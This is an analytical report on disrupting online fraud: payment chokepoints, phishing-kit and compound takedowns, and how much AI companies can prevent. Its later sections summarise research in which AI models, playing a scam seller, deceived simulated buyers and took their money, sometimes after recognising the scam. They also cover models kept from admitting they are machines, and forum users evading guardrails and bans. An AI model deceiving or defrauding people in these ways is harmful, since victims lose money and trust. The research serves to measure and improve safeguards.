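The American action on September 9, 2026, went further. The Treasury sanctioned Xinbi and the developers of both the wallet and the messaging app. Prosecutors obtained a warrant to seize Xinbi's Telegram channels, and Telegram banned Xinbi. The government also seized $52.8 million from 52 cryptocurrency wallets. A week before the action, Xinbi had hosted more than 4,600 vendors. Fox Business' *Pirro targets illicit Chinese-language marketplace accused of defrauding Americans* reports that the US attorney, Jeanine Pirro, cited evidence that Xinbi was also used to recruit trafficking victims for scam compounds.

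These reports date from September 2026, within days of the ban, so they can't show where the vendors went. Tom Robinson, a co-founder of the blockchain-analysis company Elliptic, told Reddick that Xinbi would probably try to relaunch but would find it very hard under the sanctions. The experience of 2025 suggests that any move to the remaining marketplaces would be visible within a few months. Telegram and the two governments have now acted against the largest marketplaces, but the 2011 software campaign succeeded by also pursuing every new account.

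Closing a marketplace removes its escrow service, but the launderers remain. A group that has used the same launderer for years can keep dealing with them by private message. A newcomer who relied on escrow has to send money to strangers again and risk being cheated, which used to keep beginners poor. So these closures probably do more to keep new offenders out than to slow the large operations.

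### Freezing the money

The United States set up the Scam Center Strike Force in November 2025, and much of its work is freezing cryptocurrency. By late February 2026 it had frozen or seized more than $580 million, according to the IRS's *D.C. Scam Center Strike Force seizures of cryptocurrency from Chinese transnational criminals* (2026). By April 23 the total was $700 million, and the Strike Force had also seized 503 scam websites, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers*. The Strike Force froze or seized far more in its first three or four months than in the next two, though a few large cases could explain the difference.

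If the Strike Force kept freezing $700 million every half-year, it would freeze $1.4 billion a year, about 7% of the $20.9 billion in cyber-enabled losses that the FBI recorded for 2025. The true share of stolen money frozen is probably lower, because many victims never report, the scammers also rob people outside the United States, and some of the frozen money may come from earlier years. The call centers already paid their payment providers 10–17%, and a well-run operation could absorb a 7% loss as another fee.

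These percentages understate what victims could gain. The Washington Examiner's *DOJ cracks down on Southeast Asian crypto scams that used forced labor* (2026) reports that Pirro plans to return the money, although it could take time. Freezes also affect some operations more than others. An operation that loses a month's takings may be unable to pay its staff or suppliers, even if the average operation loses only 7%.

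Funds can be frozen because most of this trade uses one currency. Xinbi's users paid mainly in USDT, a stablecoin (a cryptocurrency designed to stay worth one dollar) issued by Tether. Tether can freeze USDT in anyone's wallet, which gives it power over thousands of vendors, and it cooperated with the Strike Force.

Xinbi quickly responded by announcing a move to a different stablecoin that is harder to freeze, but it can't make launderers and exchanges accept the new coin. If they still want USDT, vendors will have to pay someone to convert their coins, and that person may be easier to find. If they accept the new coin, each freeze will weaken Tether's power over this trade.

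The table applies the four tests to the places where money moves.

| | How many depend on it | How few suppliers | Time to replace | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card-accepting banks, 2010–2012 | Nearly all spam-advertised shops | 13 banks, three of them behind 95% of the spam | Days to weeks; years for a new kind of supplier | Visa and Mastercard |
| Money mules | Most operations that take bank transfers or need cash | Very many people, each usable only briefly | Unknown | Each bank, for its own customers |
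| Guarantee marketplaces | Thousands of vendors and their customers | A few large ones | About a month for one vendor, months for the trade | Telegram, stablecoin issuers and governments |
| USDT | Most trade on Xinbi | One issuer | Unknown | Tether |

Money mules are scarce, but their accounts are spread across thousands of banks, so no single company can cut off the supply as Visa could with card payments. The banks have to find these accounts one at a time, and they will do so only if they have a reason to.

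### Who pays for the loss?

Regulation E gives banks a reason to stop fraudulent transfers. After a thief uses a stolen password, the victim's bank refunds her and tries to take the money back from the mule's account. If the mule has already sent it on and can't repay, one of the two banks loses the money. In *Phishing and Money Mules*, Florêncio and Herley compare letting a customer make an irreversible payment with granting a loan. A careful bank would first check whether the money was the customer's, for instance by asking the bank it came from. Such checks shorten the time a mule account can be used, because victims might otherwise take weeks to notice the theft.

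Banks can recover much of the stolen money when they act in time. Florêncio and Herley list five thefts, reported by the journalist Brian Krebs, from American businesses and a charity. The thieves transferred about $5 million in total, and the banks blocked or reversed about $4 million (80%). Five cases from a reporter's blog may not be typical. A 2007 report to the US Congress estimated that banks recovered only 30% of the value of fraudulent checks.

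Most victims of organized fraud lack this protection because they authorized the payment. Their bank can argue that it followed instructions, and the mule's bank owes them nothing. Britain changed this in October 2024 by requiring banks to refund most people who are tricked into making domestic bank transfers. The sending bank splits the cost with the receiving bank, which is best placed to notice a mule.

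Refunding authorized payments makes false claims easier. Under Regulation E, a customer who sends her savings to a friend and reports a theft normally has to explain how a thief got into her account. If refunds also cover payments she made herself, she only has to say that someone deceived her. Banks therefore have to investigate the customer's story as well as the transfer, and some honest victims will have trouble proving they were deceived.

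Delaying payments is cheaper, but it helps against some scams much more than others. American rules have long made banks release most electronic deposits within two business days, while allowing longer holds on large deposits and new accounts. A longer wait gives victims time to talk to someone before the money is gone, which could stop many frauds that depend on panic, such as a call from someone posing as a relative in trouble. But a romance-baiting victim who has trusted an invented person for three months will probably still trust them after a three-day delay, and may defend the payment when the bank calls.

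The effects of these rules are hard to measure. If losses from bank transfers fall after a country introduces refunds, scammers may have started asking for cards, cash or cryptocurrency instead. Researchers would need to compare total losses across all payment methods with those in similar countries that didn't change their rules. Banks could also publish how long mule accounts stay open, which would show fairly directly whether receiving banks had become more careful.

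### Forged papers and willing recruits

AI could ease the shortage of accounts by forging documents to open accounts in false names and by recruiting more people to lend theirs. TRM Labs reports that Xinbi's vendors offered fake identity documents and deepfake tools, and Amerhauser and Goodwin write that AI makes fraudulent documents instantly. Neither source gives the number of accounts opened with such products.

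In 2011, Florêncio and Herley saw two obstacles to forgery. American banks at the time required an identity document, a Social Security number and a visit to a branch, usually under a camera. Forging papers was possible but raised the effort, expense and risk. Accounts opened with forged papers were also short-lived, because banks quickly froze any that received stolen money. A thief with 1,000 transfers to make needs 200 accounts if each can take five transfers before the bank freezes it, and 500 if each can take only two.

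AI changes the first part of this argument more than the second. It makes forgeries cheaper, and customers can open some accounts without visiting a branch. But a forged passport doesn't hide the pattern of a new account that receives large sums from strangers and sends them straight on. In the formula above, forgery raises *M*, the number of accounts, and monitoring lowers *K*, the money each one passes on. If an operation doubles its accounts and the banks halve the money that gets through each, the total stays the same.

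In mule recruitment, I worry more about conversation than documents, and language models are well suited to conversation. Florêncio and Herley argued that thieves could steal passwords on an industrial scale but couldn't recruit mules that way, because someone had to talk each mule into the job, often with a story about working from home. Language models greatly reduce that labor, so if the mule shortage of 2011 was partly due to the work of persuading people, as it may have been, recruitment is a less reliable chokepoint than it looks.

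Two things should still limit how much money a fraud operation can move through mules. A recruit's real account usually lasts only briefly, so the operation has to keep finding new people, and each one leaves a name and a bank record for the police. Mules also tend to be poor, and a bank that treats irreversible payments like loans will let a student with an empty account send much less than a homeowner. If language models make recruiting easier, operations would gain many mules who could each send only small amounts.

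Launderers' fees should show which effect is stronger. If models are producing many more usable accounts, competition should push fees below the 10–17% that the call centers paid. If banks are closing accounts faster than operations can replace them while victims become easier to find, fees should rise, and each closed account will cost the fraud operation more than before.

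## Do takedowns of tool sellers, hosts and compounds last?

Besides going after the money, police and technology companies have seized phishing kits' websites, cut off hosting and internet connections, and raided scam compounds. A seized service can stay offline while its customers switch to a competitor. Judging a takedown therefore requires measuring activity both at the target and at the alternatives available to its customers. For most of these actions, at best only the target's activity has been measured.

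### Four counts of one phishing kit

The best-documented case is Tycoon2FA, a phishing kit that customers rented for a few hundred dollars a month. Its fake Microsoft and Google login pages could get past the extra security codes that many companies require. On March 4, 2026, Microsoft, Europol and their partners seized 330 of its domains. Cloudflare also removed the kit's projects from its network, according to its *Threat brief* (2026).

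Several companies then counted the Tycoon 2FA attacks they could see. CrowdStrike's *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* gives an early count. Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* (2026) covers March and April, and ITPro's *Tycoon 2FA is down, but not out* has figures from the security company Barracuda for about the first month. Microsoft's quarterly *Email threat landscape* (2026) follows the kit until July.

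| Who counted | Before the seizure | Afterward |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike | Not given | A quarter of the earlier level on March 4–5, then back to that level |
| Okta | 885 attempts in the month before | 1,470 in the rest of March, 631 in April |
| Barracuda | About 9 million a month, implied by its percentages | Just over 2 million a month, down 77% |
| Microsoft | 8.9 million messages in February | About 7.6 million in March, 5.9 million in April, 1.5 million in May, 1.2 million in June, 21,000 in July |

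Data through March suggested that the seizure had failed, but by July the kit had almost disappeared from Microsoft's data. Although Microsoft is judging its own operation, a fall from 8.9 million messages to 21,000 is hard to explain without it.

The seizure probably doesn't explain the whole decline, though. Okta's detections had already dropped 92%, from 11,199 in July 2025 to 885 in the month before the seizure. By Microsoft's count, the steepest monthly drop before July came in May, two months after the police acted. The kit may already have been losing customers, and the seizure may have sped up the loss.

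The companies disagree about where those customers went. Barracuda's *Tycoon 2FA didn’t die — it’s scattered everywhere* (2026) reports that rival kits such as Mamba 2FA, EvilProxy and Sneaky 2FA rushed to take over the market. According to SecurityWeek, Barracuda's combined total for those three and Tycoon2FA rose from roughly 20 million attacks to over 23 million. If Tycoon2FA fell from 9 million to 2 million, the other three must have grown from about 11 million to 21 million, which is more than Tycoon2FA lost. Microsoft found that customers had not moved to replacements at anywhere near the earlier scale.

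Phishing pages behind a "prove you're human" test, which keeps security scanners out, allow a rough check of whether criminals moved to rival kits after the Tycoon2FA seizure. Tycoon2FA accounted for 41% of these sites in March and 12% in June, while Microsoft's count of such attacks fell from nearly 12 million to 2.2 million. If the kit's share of attacks matched its share of sites, attacks that didn't use it also fell, from about 7 million to 1.9 million. That is evidence against a rush to rival kits, at least until June, but it also means something besides the seizure was reducing attacks.

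These attacks rose again between July and September, according to Microsoft's November report, partly through a type of image attachment once common in Tycoon2FA attacks. The kit was nearly gone by then. This fits Barracuda's view that other kits still use Tycoon2FA's code and methods.

Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026) says Tycoon2FA's own rise likely stemmed from earlier action against two rivals, Caffeine and RaccoonO365. The timing fits Caffeine better, because Microsoft seized RaccoonO365's websites in September 2025, when Okta's count of Tycoon2FA attacks had already peaked.

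Some of Tycoon2FA's users seem to have switched to a different trick, in which the victim approves the attacker's device on a genuine login page. A service called EvilTokens sold this trick ready-made. Fadilpašić reported in June that its AI-enabled attacks had grown by 1,380% that year (*'Organised crime operating like a tech startup'*, 2026). By September EvilTokens was offline too, after two arrests and the seizure of dozens of websites (Fadilpašić, *Microsoft takes down AI-boosted phishing tool that hit 12,000 accounts*, 2026).

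### Outsider, LabHost and the newest cases

Google sued the operators of Outsider, a kit for phishing by text message, on June 12, 2026. The FBI announced the next day that it had seized the kit's main servers, an online shop, thousands of domains and about $100,000 from payment wallets. *Outsider Phishing Kit Survives Takedown With 700 New Pages* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Group-IB had linked more than 10,000 domains to Outsider before the operation and found over 700 new ones afterward.

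The significance of the 700 new domains depends on how long they took to appear. If the 10,000 domains date from the six months that Group-IB studied, they appeared at about 1,700 a month. The new ones would be about 40% of that rate if they all appeared within a month, and about 15% if they were spread over the whole period to early September. On these estimates, Outsider survived but shrank by more than half. Its seller has deleted the Telegram channel for customers, who numbered only about 230, and some of them appear to be still using the kit they already have.

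In April 2024, London's Metropolitan Police and forces in other countries also targeted customers. They closed LabHost, a phishing service with about 2,000 registered users, arrested 37 people, and sent up to 800 users personal messages saying that they had been identified. Unlike a domain seizure, such a warning can still deter customers after they switch to another phishing kit.

The newest actions are too recent to judge. In October 2026, Microsoft and Japan's National Police Agency obtained a US court order against three phishing platforms: YAM Store, CoGUI and Iron Man. According to *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals* (Greig, 2026), the platforms had sent more than 750 million messages to Microsoft's customers since January. Microsoft's *The hidden network* (2026) says the operation also covered a marketplace selling tools and infrastructure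 for phishing. Acting against several competitors and a shared supplier at the same time leaves customers with fewer alternatives, which is roughly why the campaign against pirated software worked in 2011.

### What studies of attack-for-hire sites found

All these counts come from companies that sell security products. Academics have better data on attack-for-hire sites, which let anyone knock a website or a home connection offline for a few dollars a month by flooding it with traffic. Researchers run sensors that record many of these attacks worldwide, so they can measure the harm as well as count the sellers.

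Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019), in *DDoS Hide & Seek*, studied five months of internet traffic around the FBI's seizure of 15 sites selling DDoS attacks in December 2018. Attack traffic fell only temporarily, and one site quickly resumed under a new address.

*Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) measured the effects of a larger campaign four years later. In December 2022, police seized the domains of the 48 largest sites, about half of those in business. Twenty-three never returned. The other 25 came back after a median of 19 hours, but their new addresses drew 80–90% fewer visitors than the old ones. Attacks worldwide fell by 20–40% but recovered within about six weeks. In May 2023, police seized 11 sites, nine of them for the second time. All 11 returned, and the number of attacks hardly changed.

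Even the six-week dip may be partly seasonal, since two of the four datasets also show a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The seized sites never regained their visitors, so the recovery came from elsewhere. Vu and colleagues point to small new sites. The two largest sellers, which claimed over half of all attacks, also survived both waves of takedowns.

Search advertising did nearly as well as the seizures and was much cheaper. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on ads telling people who searched for these services that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stayed flat for six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising, but the effect faded soon after the ads stopped.

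Attack-for-hire sites and phishing kits are sold in much the same way. Both trades rent a ready-made tool to people with little skill, advertise on Telegram, and can move to a new domain in hours. Their customers are less alike. Police believe that many users of attack-for-hire sites are minors, who are probably easier to scare off than people who live on fraud. But a phishing kit has to keep up with banks' and email providers' latest defenses, while a flood of traffic is much the same whoever sells it. A good kit is therefore harder to replace, which may be why Tycoon2FA was still shrinking four months later.

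We can't infer much about long scams from either trade. A romance-baiting victim may have an imaginary balance on a fake trading site for weeks, so seizing the site could also break the victim's trust. That would hurt the scammers more than losing a phishing page, but this is a guess, and nobody has counted how many victims stop paying when the site disappears.

### Hosts, phone numbers and satellite dishes

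The operators of the Tycoon2FA phishing kit found new hosts quickly. Before the seizure, most of the attacks that Okta detected came from three companies' networks. New infrastructure appeared within one or two days afterward, and soon only one of the three companies still hosted the kit, along with four new ones. After losing Cloudflare, the operators registered more than 40% of their new domains under Russia's .ru, where American courts have little influence.

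Action against a supplier that many kits share might have more effect. Microsoft suggests that its disruption of RedVDS, a service that many Tycoon2FA customers used to send email, may explain part of the 54% fall in the kit's volume in January 2026. The evidence is thin, because volume had already dropped sharply in December and rose 44% in February.

Governments can also forbid companies to deal with a host. In May 2025 the US Treasury sanctioned Funnull, a company in the Philippines that the Treasury linked to most of the cryptocurrency investment scam sites reported to the FBI. Funnull had rented IP addresses in bulk from large cloud providers and resold them to fraudsters. American providers must stop serving a sanctioned company, but they can do so only if they recognize it, and a reseller can reopen under another name.

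Phone numbers are harder to target because so many sellers offer them. Lu and Butler found scam messages from numbers in 106 countries, and they note that rented numbers and disposable SIM cards let scammers switch soon after a platform blocks them. Some suppliers are large, though. In October 2025, Europol announced the seizure of 1,200 devices in Latvia that held 40,000 active SIM cards. Customers of the service that used these devices had opened more than 49 million online accounts with its numbers.

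The price of an account would show whether such raids work. If a raid doubled that price, on the earlier assumptions an automated chat would cost about $1.72 instead of 86.5 cents, and an operation would need one payment in 35 chats to break even instead of one in 70. The cost of a chat written by a worker would rise from $1.15 to $2.00, a smaller proportional increase. Raids on account sellers should therefore hurt operations more as they automate, provided that the price rises and stays up.

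Satellite internet has far fewer suppliers. Compounds in Myanmar use SpaceX's Starlink, partly because it keeps working when the authorities cut other connections. In the fall of 2025, SpaceX said it had cut off 2,500 kits near scam compounds. Yet in 2026 Starlink was still the largest internet provider in Myanmar, including to scam centers, according to the Associated Press (AP). Starlink took further action with the U.S. Scam Center Strike Force in May 2026, but AP's data on new sites end that month, too early to measure the effect.

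Other American companies besides Starlink are involved. AP analyzed more than 200,000 connections made by devices at four compounds in Myanmar and found that US-registered companies carried one in five. These companies say they can't see the content of the traffic. That is true of most internet providers, and it limits what they can catch on their own. Sascha Meinrath, a telecommunications professor at Penn State, told AP that providers have little reason to look, since helping scammers costs them nothing. Britain, the European Union, Australia and Singapore have begun to introduce penalties, while the United States still relies on voluntary cooperation.

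### The compounds

The crackdowns along the Thai border were large. In February 2025, Thailand cut off electricity, fuel and internet to several border areas of Myanmar, and local militias released about 7,000 people. That October, Myanmar's army raided KK Park, said it had found more than 2,000 people there, and began to demolish the site.

The International Justice Mission, an anti-trafficking nonprofit, used satellite images to identify at least 25 new compounds built deep inside Myanmar between the fall of 2025 and June 2026. Devices at 13 or more of them went online through Starlink between early March and the end of May. AP cautions that the device data cover only a sample, so the others may be using Starlink too.

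The number of sites is a poor guide to how many people they hold. KK Park held about 30,000 people, so the new sites would need to hold an average of 1,200 each to replace it. If each held one division of 300, they would have room for 7,500, a quarter of KK Park's total. Floor area measured from the same images could narrow the estimate by giving a rough idea of how many beds and desks fit inside.

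Distance from the border may matter more than capacity. Thailand can't cut the power to a site far inside Myanmar, and captives there have much farther to go to escape. But a remote site probably relies more on satellite internet than a site within range of a Thai phone mast does. If so, the raids moved the trade out of reach of the Thai authorities and made it more dependent on Starlink, which a single American company runs. The high share of Starlink users among the new sites supports this, though AP gives no comparable share for the old ones.

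In January 2026, Cambodia made its largest arrest, of Chen Zhi, head of the Prince Group conglomerate, and sent him to China. US prosecutors had charged him with running forced-labor scam compounds. Arresting an owner differs from emptying a building because owners have the money and political contacts to rebuild. Even so, Le's November account describes operators leaving Cambodia and setting up elsewhere in smaller groups. One arrest isn't enough evidence to tell whether arresting owners works better than emptying compounds.

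The table applies the four tests used for payments.

| | How many depend on it | How few suppliers | Time to replace | Who can reach it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing kits | Many small phishing groups, few long scams | A handful of large ones, with rivals ready | Hours for the website; months or never for the customers | American courts, through domain companies |
| Hosting | Every operation with a website | Very many | One or two days for Tycoon2FA | Cloud companies and governments, but hardly at all in Russia |
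| Phone numbers and accounts | Nearly every operation | Very many, some of them huge | Probably days | Police, phone companies and platforms |
| Satellite internet | Compounds without a dependable connection | Mostly one | Unknown | Starlink |
| Compounds | Operations with captive staff | Hundreds of sites | Months | Local armies and police, often under foreign pressure |

Satellite internet does best on these tests, but only for compounds. A cell in a Johannesburg apartment can use the building's broadband.

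### Does AI make takedowns easier to survive?

Coding models could let a seller rebuild a kit sooner, but past takedowns suggest that this would help little, because the seller would still lack customers who know the new address and trust it. Attack-for-hire sites were back within a day of being taken down in December 2022, before coding models were much use. Suppose a site with 100 visitors a day is down for 19 hours and then loses 85% of its visitors. It would lose about 80 visits during the outage and 85 every day afterward. A model that rebuilt the site instantly would prevent only the first loss.

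There is good evidence that relaunching was already quick, but extending this to phishing kits is an inference. Models may matter more for sellers building something new. A rival could add Tycoon2FA's features sooner, or a fraud operation could write its own trading platform instead of renting one. No one has measured either effect. Publicity doesn't settle the question. Fadilpašić (2026), in *FBI takes out huge AI-powered phishing service using over a million URLs*, calls Outsider AI-powered, while Mascellino's account of Group-IB's research mentions 267 ready-made templates but not AI.

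Smaller crews would make raids less effective. If the slimmed-down division in the earlier example spread its 170 people over five houses, a raid on one would cut about $670,000 from its $3.3 million a month. Police would need to find and raid all five to stop the whole division, instead of a single compound.

This argument is also mostly inference. The smaller groups Le describes exist, but they formed because of a crackdown, and no source shows that AI made them possible. Microsoft describes one actor who reached more than 67,000 people at 42,000 organizations in under three hours in June 2026, with requests for payroll changes and customer records. This shows that one person can reach many targets, but ordinary scripts sent the messages, and someone still had to handle the replies, which a model could do. Meanwhile, people in Myanmar were paying to build 25 new compounds, which suggests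 the industry still needs buildings full of workers.

Dependence on software vendors is the one change that might help the police. If many operations rely on a few vendors, such as 007TG and the maker of KT Smart Translation, closing one could disrupt many of them at once, as losing a bank once disrupted many pharmacies. But AP and C4ADS named those two because they had evidence about them, so there may well be others.

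The closure of 007TG is the closest thing to a test of whether takedowns last. Compounds were still opening the following spring, but this is weak evidence because nobody measured how 007TG's customers managed in the meantime. They had easy substitutes, since a worker can go back to pasting messages into a chatbot. The vendors' software is also legal to sell to ordinary businesses, so seizing it is harder to justify than seizing a phishing kit. The suites depended mainly on ChatGPT and Gemini, so the companies that run those models could cut off a vendor without a court order.

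## How much can AI companies prevent?

An AI company can close a customer's account in minutes, without a warrant or help from a foreign police force. Scam compounds already depend on ChatGPT for daily work, and only a few companies run the strongest models. Access to models therefore does well on three of the four tests for a chokepoint. The fourth is how long scammers need to replace a lost supplier, and for translation they need a few seconds. According to Di Girolamo, KT Smart Translation, the chat software from the Myanmar compounds, offers Google Translate, DeepL and the Korean service Papago alongside ChatGPT.

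### Friction for beginners

Guardrails are the training, filters and account checks meant to keep people from using a model for harm. The best evidence that they work comes from Hughes and colleagues, whose study of cybercrime forums runs to December 2025. Forum users had some early success bypassing the safeguards on mainstream chatbots, but from late 2024 they complained that working methods were hard to find and usually lasted a few days or a week. Users turned their attention to open-weight models, whose safeguards don't change after release, but these were generally much weaker and slower and needed a lot of computing power to run. Hughes and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of the AI industry, call this compelling evidence that guardrails make it harder for novices to use AI for crime at scale.

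A safeguard that people can get around may still be worth having, because each workaround takes time to find and eventually stops working. A beginner who needs two days to find a method that then works for five loses two days of every week. An operation like the Myanmar division can have one specialist find methods for 260 chat operators, so it loses little working time. Hughes and colleagues accept that guardrails don't deter motivated attackers.

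It is less clear how much guardrails explain why novices on the forums fail. Criminal chatbots sold without guardrails didn't help them much either, which suggests that something else is holding them back. Those chatbots ran on weak models, so an unrestricted version of a strong model might help more, but the forum posts aren't enough to tell. A beginner who only wants a friendly letter in good German is unlikely to trigger a guardrail.

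Account bans have a similar effect. Hughes and colleagues found an active trade in resold chatbot accounts and many requests for help with avoiding bans, so someone who loses an account can buy another. They propose tracking the price of illicit AI-made images to see whether guardrails are working. Researchers could do the same with resold accounts, where a rising price would suggest that bans were working.

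### When the request looks innocent

The translating, polishing and drafting that chat operators ask for is hard to block, because honest people make the same requests all the time.

Gressel and colleagues tested whether automatic filters could recognize romance-baiting scams. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 dialogues, each covering seven days of first contact and trust-building, with 30 to 50 turns a day. Experts on these scams checked 40% of the dialogues for realism. The researchers then ran every message through Google's Perspective, OpenAI's Moderation API and Meta's Llama Guard 3, three filters that companies offer to software developers. None correctly identified a scam. OpenAI's filter flagged 47 of the dialogues, but always by mistake. It flagged one for harassment because of a message that included the words "I'm rooting for your awkwardness".

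Llama Guard 3 did much better on cruder frauds. It flagged 97.6% of fake tax demands, which are short and threatening, and 75.6% of scams in which a supposed buyer asks for the return of an overpayment. The other two filters missed all of these too because their makers designed them mainly to catch abusive language, so their failure on romance baiting is unsurprising. Llama Guard's failure there is more informative, since it can detect fraud that is visible in the text.

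The headline figure of 0% comes from a narrow test. Each filter judged one message at a time, and the dialogues stopped before anyone asked for money. The filters are also products for outside developers, so the result doesn't measure how well OpenAI or Google can spot fraud among their own customers, whose full account activity they can review.

Companies also expect their models to admit to being machines when asked. Gressel and colleagues got past that safeguard in all 300 attempts, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They reported their findings to those three companies and Meta in August 2025. They mainly propose looking for patterns across a whole conversation, such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money.

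An AI company would find it hard to detect these scams because of the way compounds work now. An operator pastes a few messages at a time into a language model, and a senior colleague, who may use a different account, discusses money with the victim. The company could see affection in one account and investment advice in another, with nothing obvious to connect them. Usually only the fraud operation and the victim have the complete conversation.

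### Refusing, warning and giving way

A model that runs the whole conversation has much more information from which to recognize a scam. In Squire's furniture benchmark, the seller's instructions described the entire scheme without calling it a scam. The models behaved very differently.

| Model (120 conversations each) | Refused | Warned the buyer | Agreed to payment on delivery | Buyer left, or no result | Buyer paid in advance |
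|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 120 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus | 3 | 4 | 88 | 0 | 25 |
| Muse | 0 | 55 | 1 | 6 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 0 | 41 | 1 | 78 |
| Qwen | 0 | 0 | 12 | 19 | 89 |
| GPT | 0 | 0 | 29 | 1 | 90 |
| Nemotron | 0 | 0 | 1 | 27 | 92 |
| Kimi | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 99 |
| GLM | 0 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 102 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0 | 2 | 13 | 104 |

Safety tests often count refusals, a measure that would rank Kimi as the second-safest model here even though it took the fee 99 times. Opus refused only three times but took the fee only 25 times, because it usually agreed to wait for payment until the furniture arrived. In 44 of those conversations it openly dropped the script and offered honest terms. Excluding Grok, the seller had refused in only 13 of the 343 conversations in which buyers kept their money. Squire concludes that tests should score what happens to the buyer's money.

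She is right about that, but some of these concessions are weak evidence of a safeguard. GPT took the fee from all 90 of the more trusting buyers and gave way only to the guarded one. Sonnet took the fee from 78 of the 90. Nothing in their messages suggested that anything was wrong. A good haggler would also give way to a buyer who insists on paying at the door, and that buyer has mostly protected herself.

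A refusal ends the conversation without alerting the buyer, so the scammer can continue with another model. A warning, if the buyer believes it, can also help her with the next seller. In four conversations, Muse warned the buyer but resumed the pitch in its next message, and the buyer paid in three of them. Quiet concessions waste the scammer's time, but an operation that collected no money for a day would presumably notice and change models.

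Recognizing the scam often didn't prevent it. In 472 conversations, the seller identified the situation as a possible scam in its messages or written reasoning, and in 133 of these it took the money anyway. Sonnet did so in 65 of the 105 conversations where it recognized the scam. In one of them, it reasoned that the arrangement was legitimate because it intended to deliver. Squire suggests that models should consider what the other person stands to lose, and developers could train them to do this.

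The ranking may not carry over exactly to real buyers. Each model also played its own buyer, so a model trained to be wary would look safer in both roles. Opus suspected that the situation was staged in 38 of its conversations, sometimes because of an obviously fake payment address, and it might behave worse without such a clue. Neither problem affects Grok much, since it refused in its first message 110 times.

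According to Scripps News, Michael Flossman, who leads threat-intelligence engineering at OpenAI, told reporters in October 2025 that the company's models had refused when requests became clearly malicious, and that abusers had gained only "incremental efficiency". His remarks covered the cases OpenAI had disrupted by then, and they may well be accurate. But a year later, an OpenAI model played the furniture seller in all 120 conversations without refusing once. Most of the work in fraud does not look clearly malicious when the person asking describes it as a job.

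### Bans, tips and customer checks

OpenAI says that it concentrates on patterns of behavior instead of single exchanges with a model. The Poipet network shows why, since any one of its translations could have passed as ordinary work, but together they pointed to a fraud operation. According to OpenAI, its users ran dating profiles, offered bogus gambling bonuses, and posed as investment experts and as police collecting fines. The network also kept records of its workers' debts and penalties.

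OpenAI began that investigation after a tip from WhatsApp. It banned the accounts, shared information with other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the group to return. Such tips are valuable because fraudsters are rare among a chatbot's users. Suppose a detector catches 90% of fraudulent accounts and wrongly flags 0.4% of the rest, the rate at which two of the three content filters flagged ordinary chats. If one account in 10,000 belongs to a fraud operation, the detector would find 90 fraudulent accounts in a million and wrongly flag about 4,000 others, far too many to ban without checking. If a messaging app's information narrowed the search to 1,000 accounts, 200 of them fraudulent, the same detector would find 180 and wrongly flag about three.

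Banks could use these signals as well. The Poipet scammers told victims to deposit money and send screenshots of the transfers as proof. If they used ChatGPT to translate payment instructions, OpenAI's records may contain the numbers of mule accounts, which a bank could freeze the same day. OpenAI doesn't say whether any banks were among the companies it informed.

It is hard to tell how much fraud AI companies prevent by banning accounts. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, about two a month, including hackers and propagandists as well as scammers. That is few compared with the 500 or more suspected scam sites in Southeast Asia, though OpenAI may close many more accounts without publishing them. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) reports that large scam centers very often respond to a ban by trying to start again with some of their behavior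 changed. When WhatsApp closed one network's fake investment groups, the scammers told their targets that a competitor had falsely reported them. Nobody has published how long a banned operation takes to recover, which would show whether access to models is a chokepoint.

Software firms that resell access are a separate problem, because the AI company sees the vendor instead of the person using the model. Di Girolamo recommends checking customers' identities before letting them build products on a model. His findings suggest that a basic check would catch some vendors and miss others. KT claims to be run by a Singaporean company, but no such company appears in Singapore's register. The 007TG suite seems to have belonged to HiSeven, which would probably have passed such a check because it was a registered Singaporean firm with a public agreement with Alibaba Cloud.

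A better check would also look at traffic. If many scam workers send requests through one vendor's account, the pattern should be easier to see there than in any single worker's account. Di Girolamo similarly suggests that translation providers could monitor the volume and origin of requests. But vendors also serve honest businesses, so an AI company would need to ask them who their customers are.

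The companies' response to AP's findings was not very reassuring. OpenAI banned three accounts after seeing them, but AP (2026) doesn't say who held the accounts. The bans could have affected a great many workers if the accounts belonged to vendors, but the effect was negligible if they belonged to individual scammers. OpenAI and Google both told AP that they had robust programs to disrupt scammers. The reporters found no evidence that the companies had broken the law, but questioned how vigorously they enforce their own terms, which forbid illegal activity.

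| Lever | What it can catch | What it misses | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model | Scams that the model itself carries out | Translating and polishing for a human scammer | Large differences between models, with simulated buyers (Squire) |
| Filtering single messages | Threats and crude demands for money | Friendly conversation | No romance-baiting dialogues detected (Gressel and colleagues) |
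| Watching accounts over time | Groups that mix several schemes, or scams and staff records | Work spread over many accounts | Published bans, but no measure of fraud prevented (OpenAI) |
| Checking firms that resell access | Vendors with no traceable owner | Registered firms that don't ask who their customers are | None; a proposal (Di Girolamo) |
| Sharing signals | Networks that another company has already noticed | Networks that nobody has noticed | The Poipet case (OpenAI) |

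### Models that nobody can withdraw

All of these measures except training depend on someone running the model for the customer. The maker of an open-weight model can't see or ban people who run it themselves. If commercial companies became much better at catching fraudsters, the fraudsters would most likely switch to open-weight models.

The downloadable models that forum users complained about were a poor substitute for closed ones. Squire's results from November 2026 suggest that this is no longer true for a short scam. Her six open-weight models obtained payment in 544 of 720 conversations (76%), while the four closed models did so in 193 of 480 (40%), or 54% without Grok. The gap mostly reflects how readily the models went along with the scam, but a scammer would still lose nothing by switching to an open-weight model. The four cheapest models per payment were all open-weight. One of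 them, Qwen, has 27 billion parameters, small enough to run on a single well-equipped computer, and obtained 89 payments, compared with 90 for GPT.

The gap between commercial and open-weight models may be wider for other work. The program that won volunteers' trust over seven days used commercial models, and nobody has repeated that experiment with an open-weight one. The small open-weight models that Czybik and colleagues tested wrote much less effective phishing emails than a careful person did.

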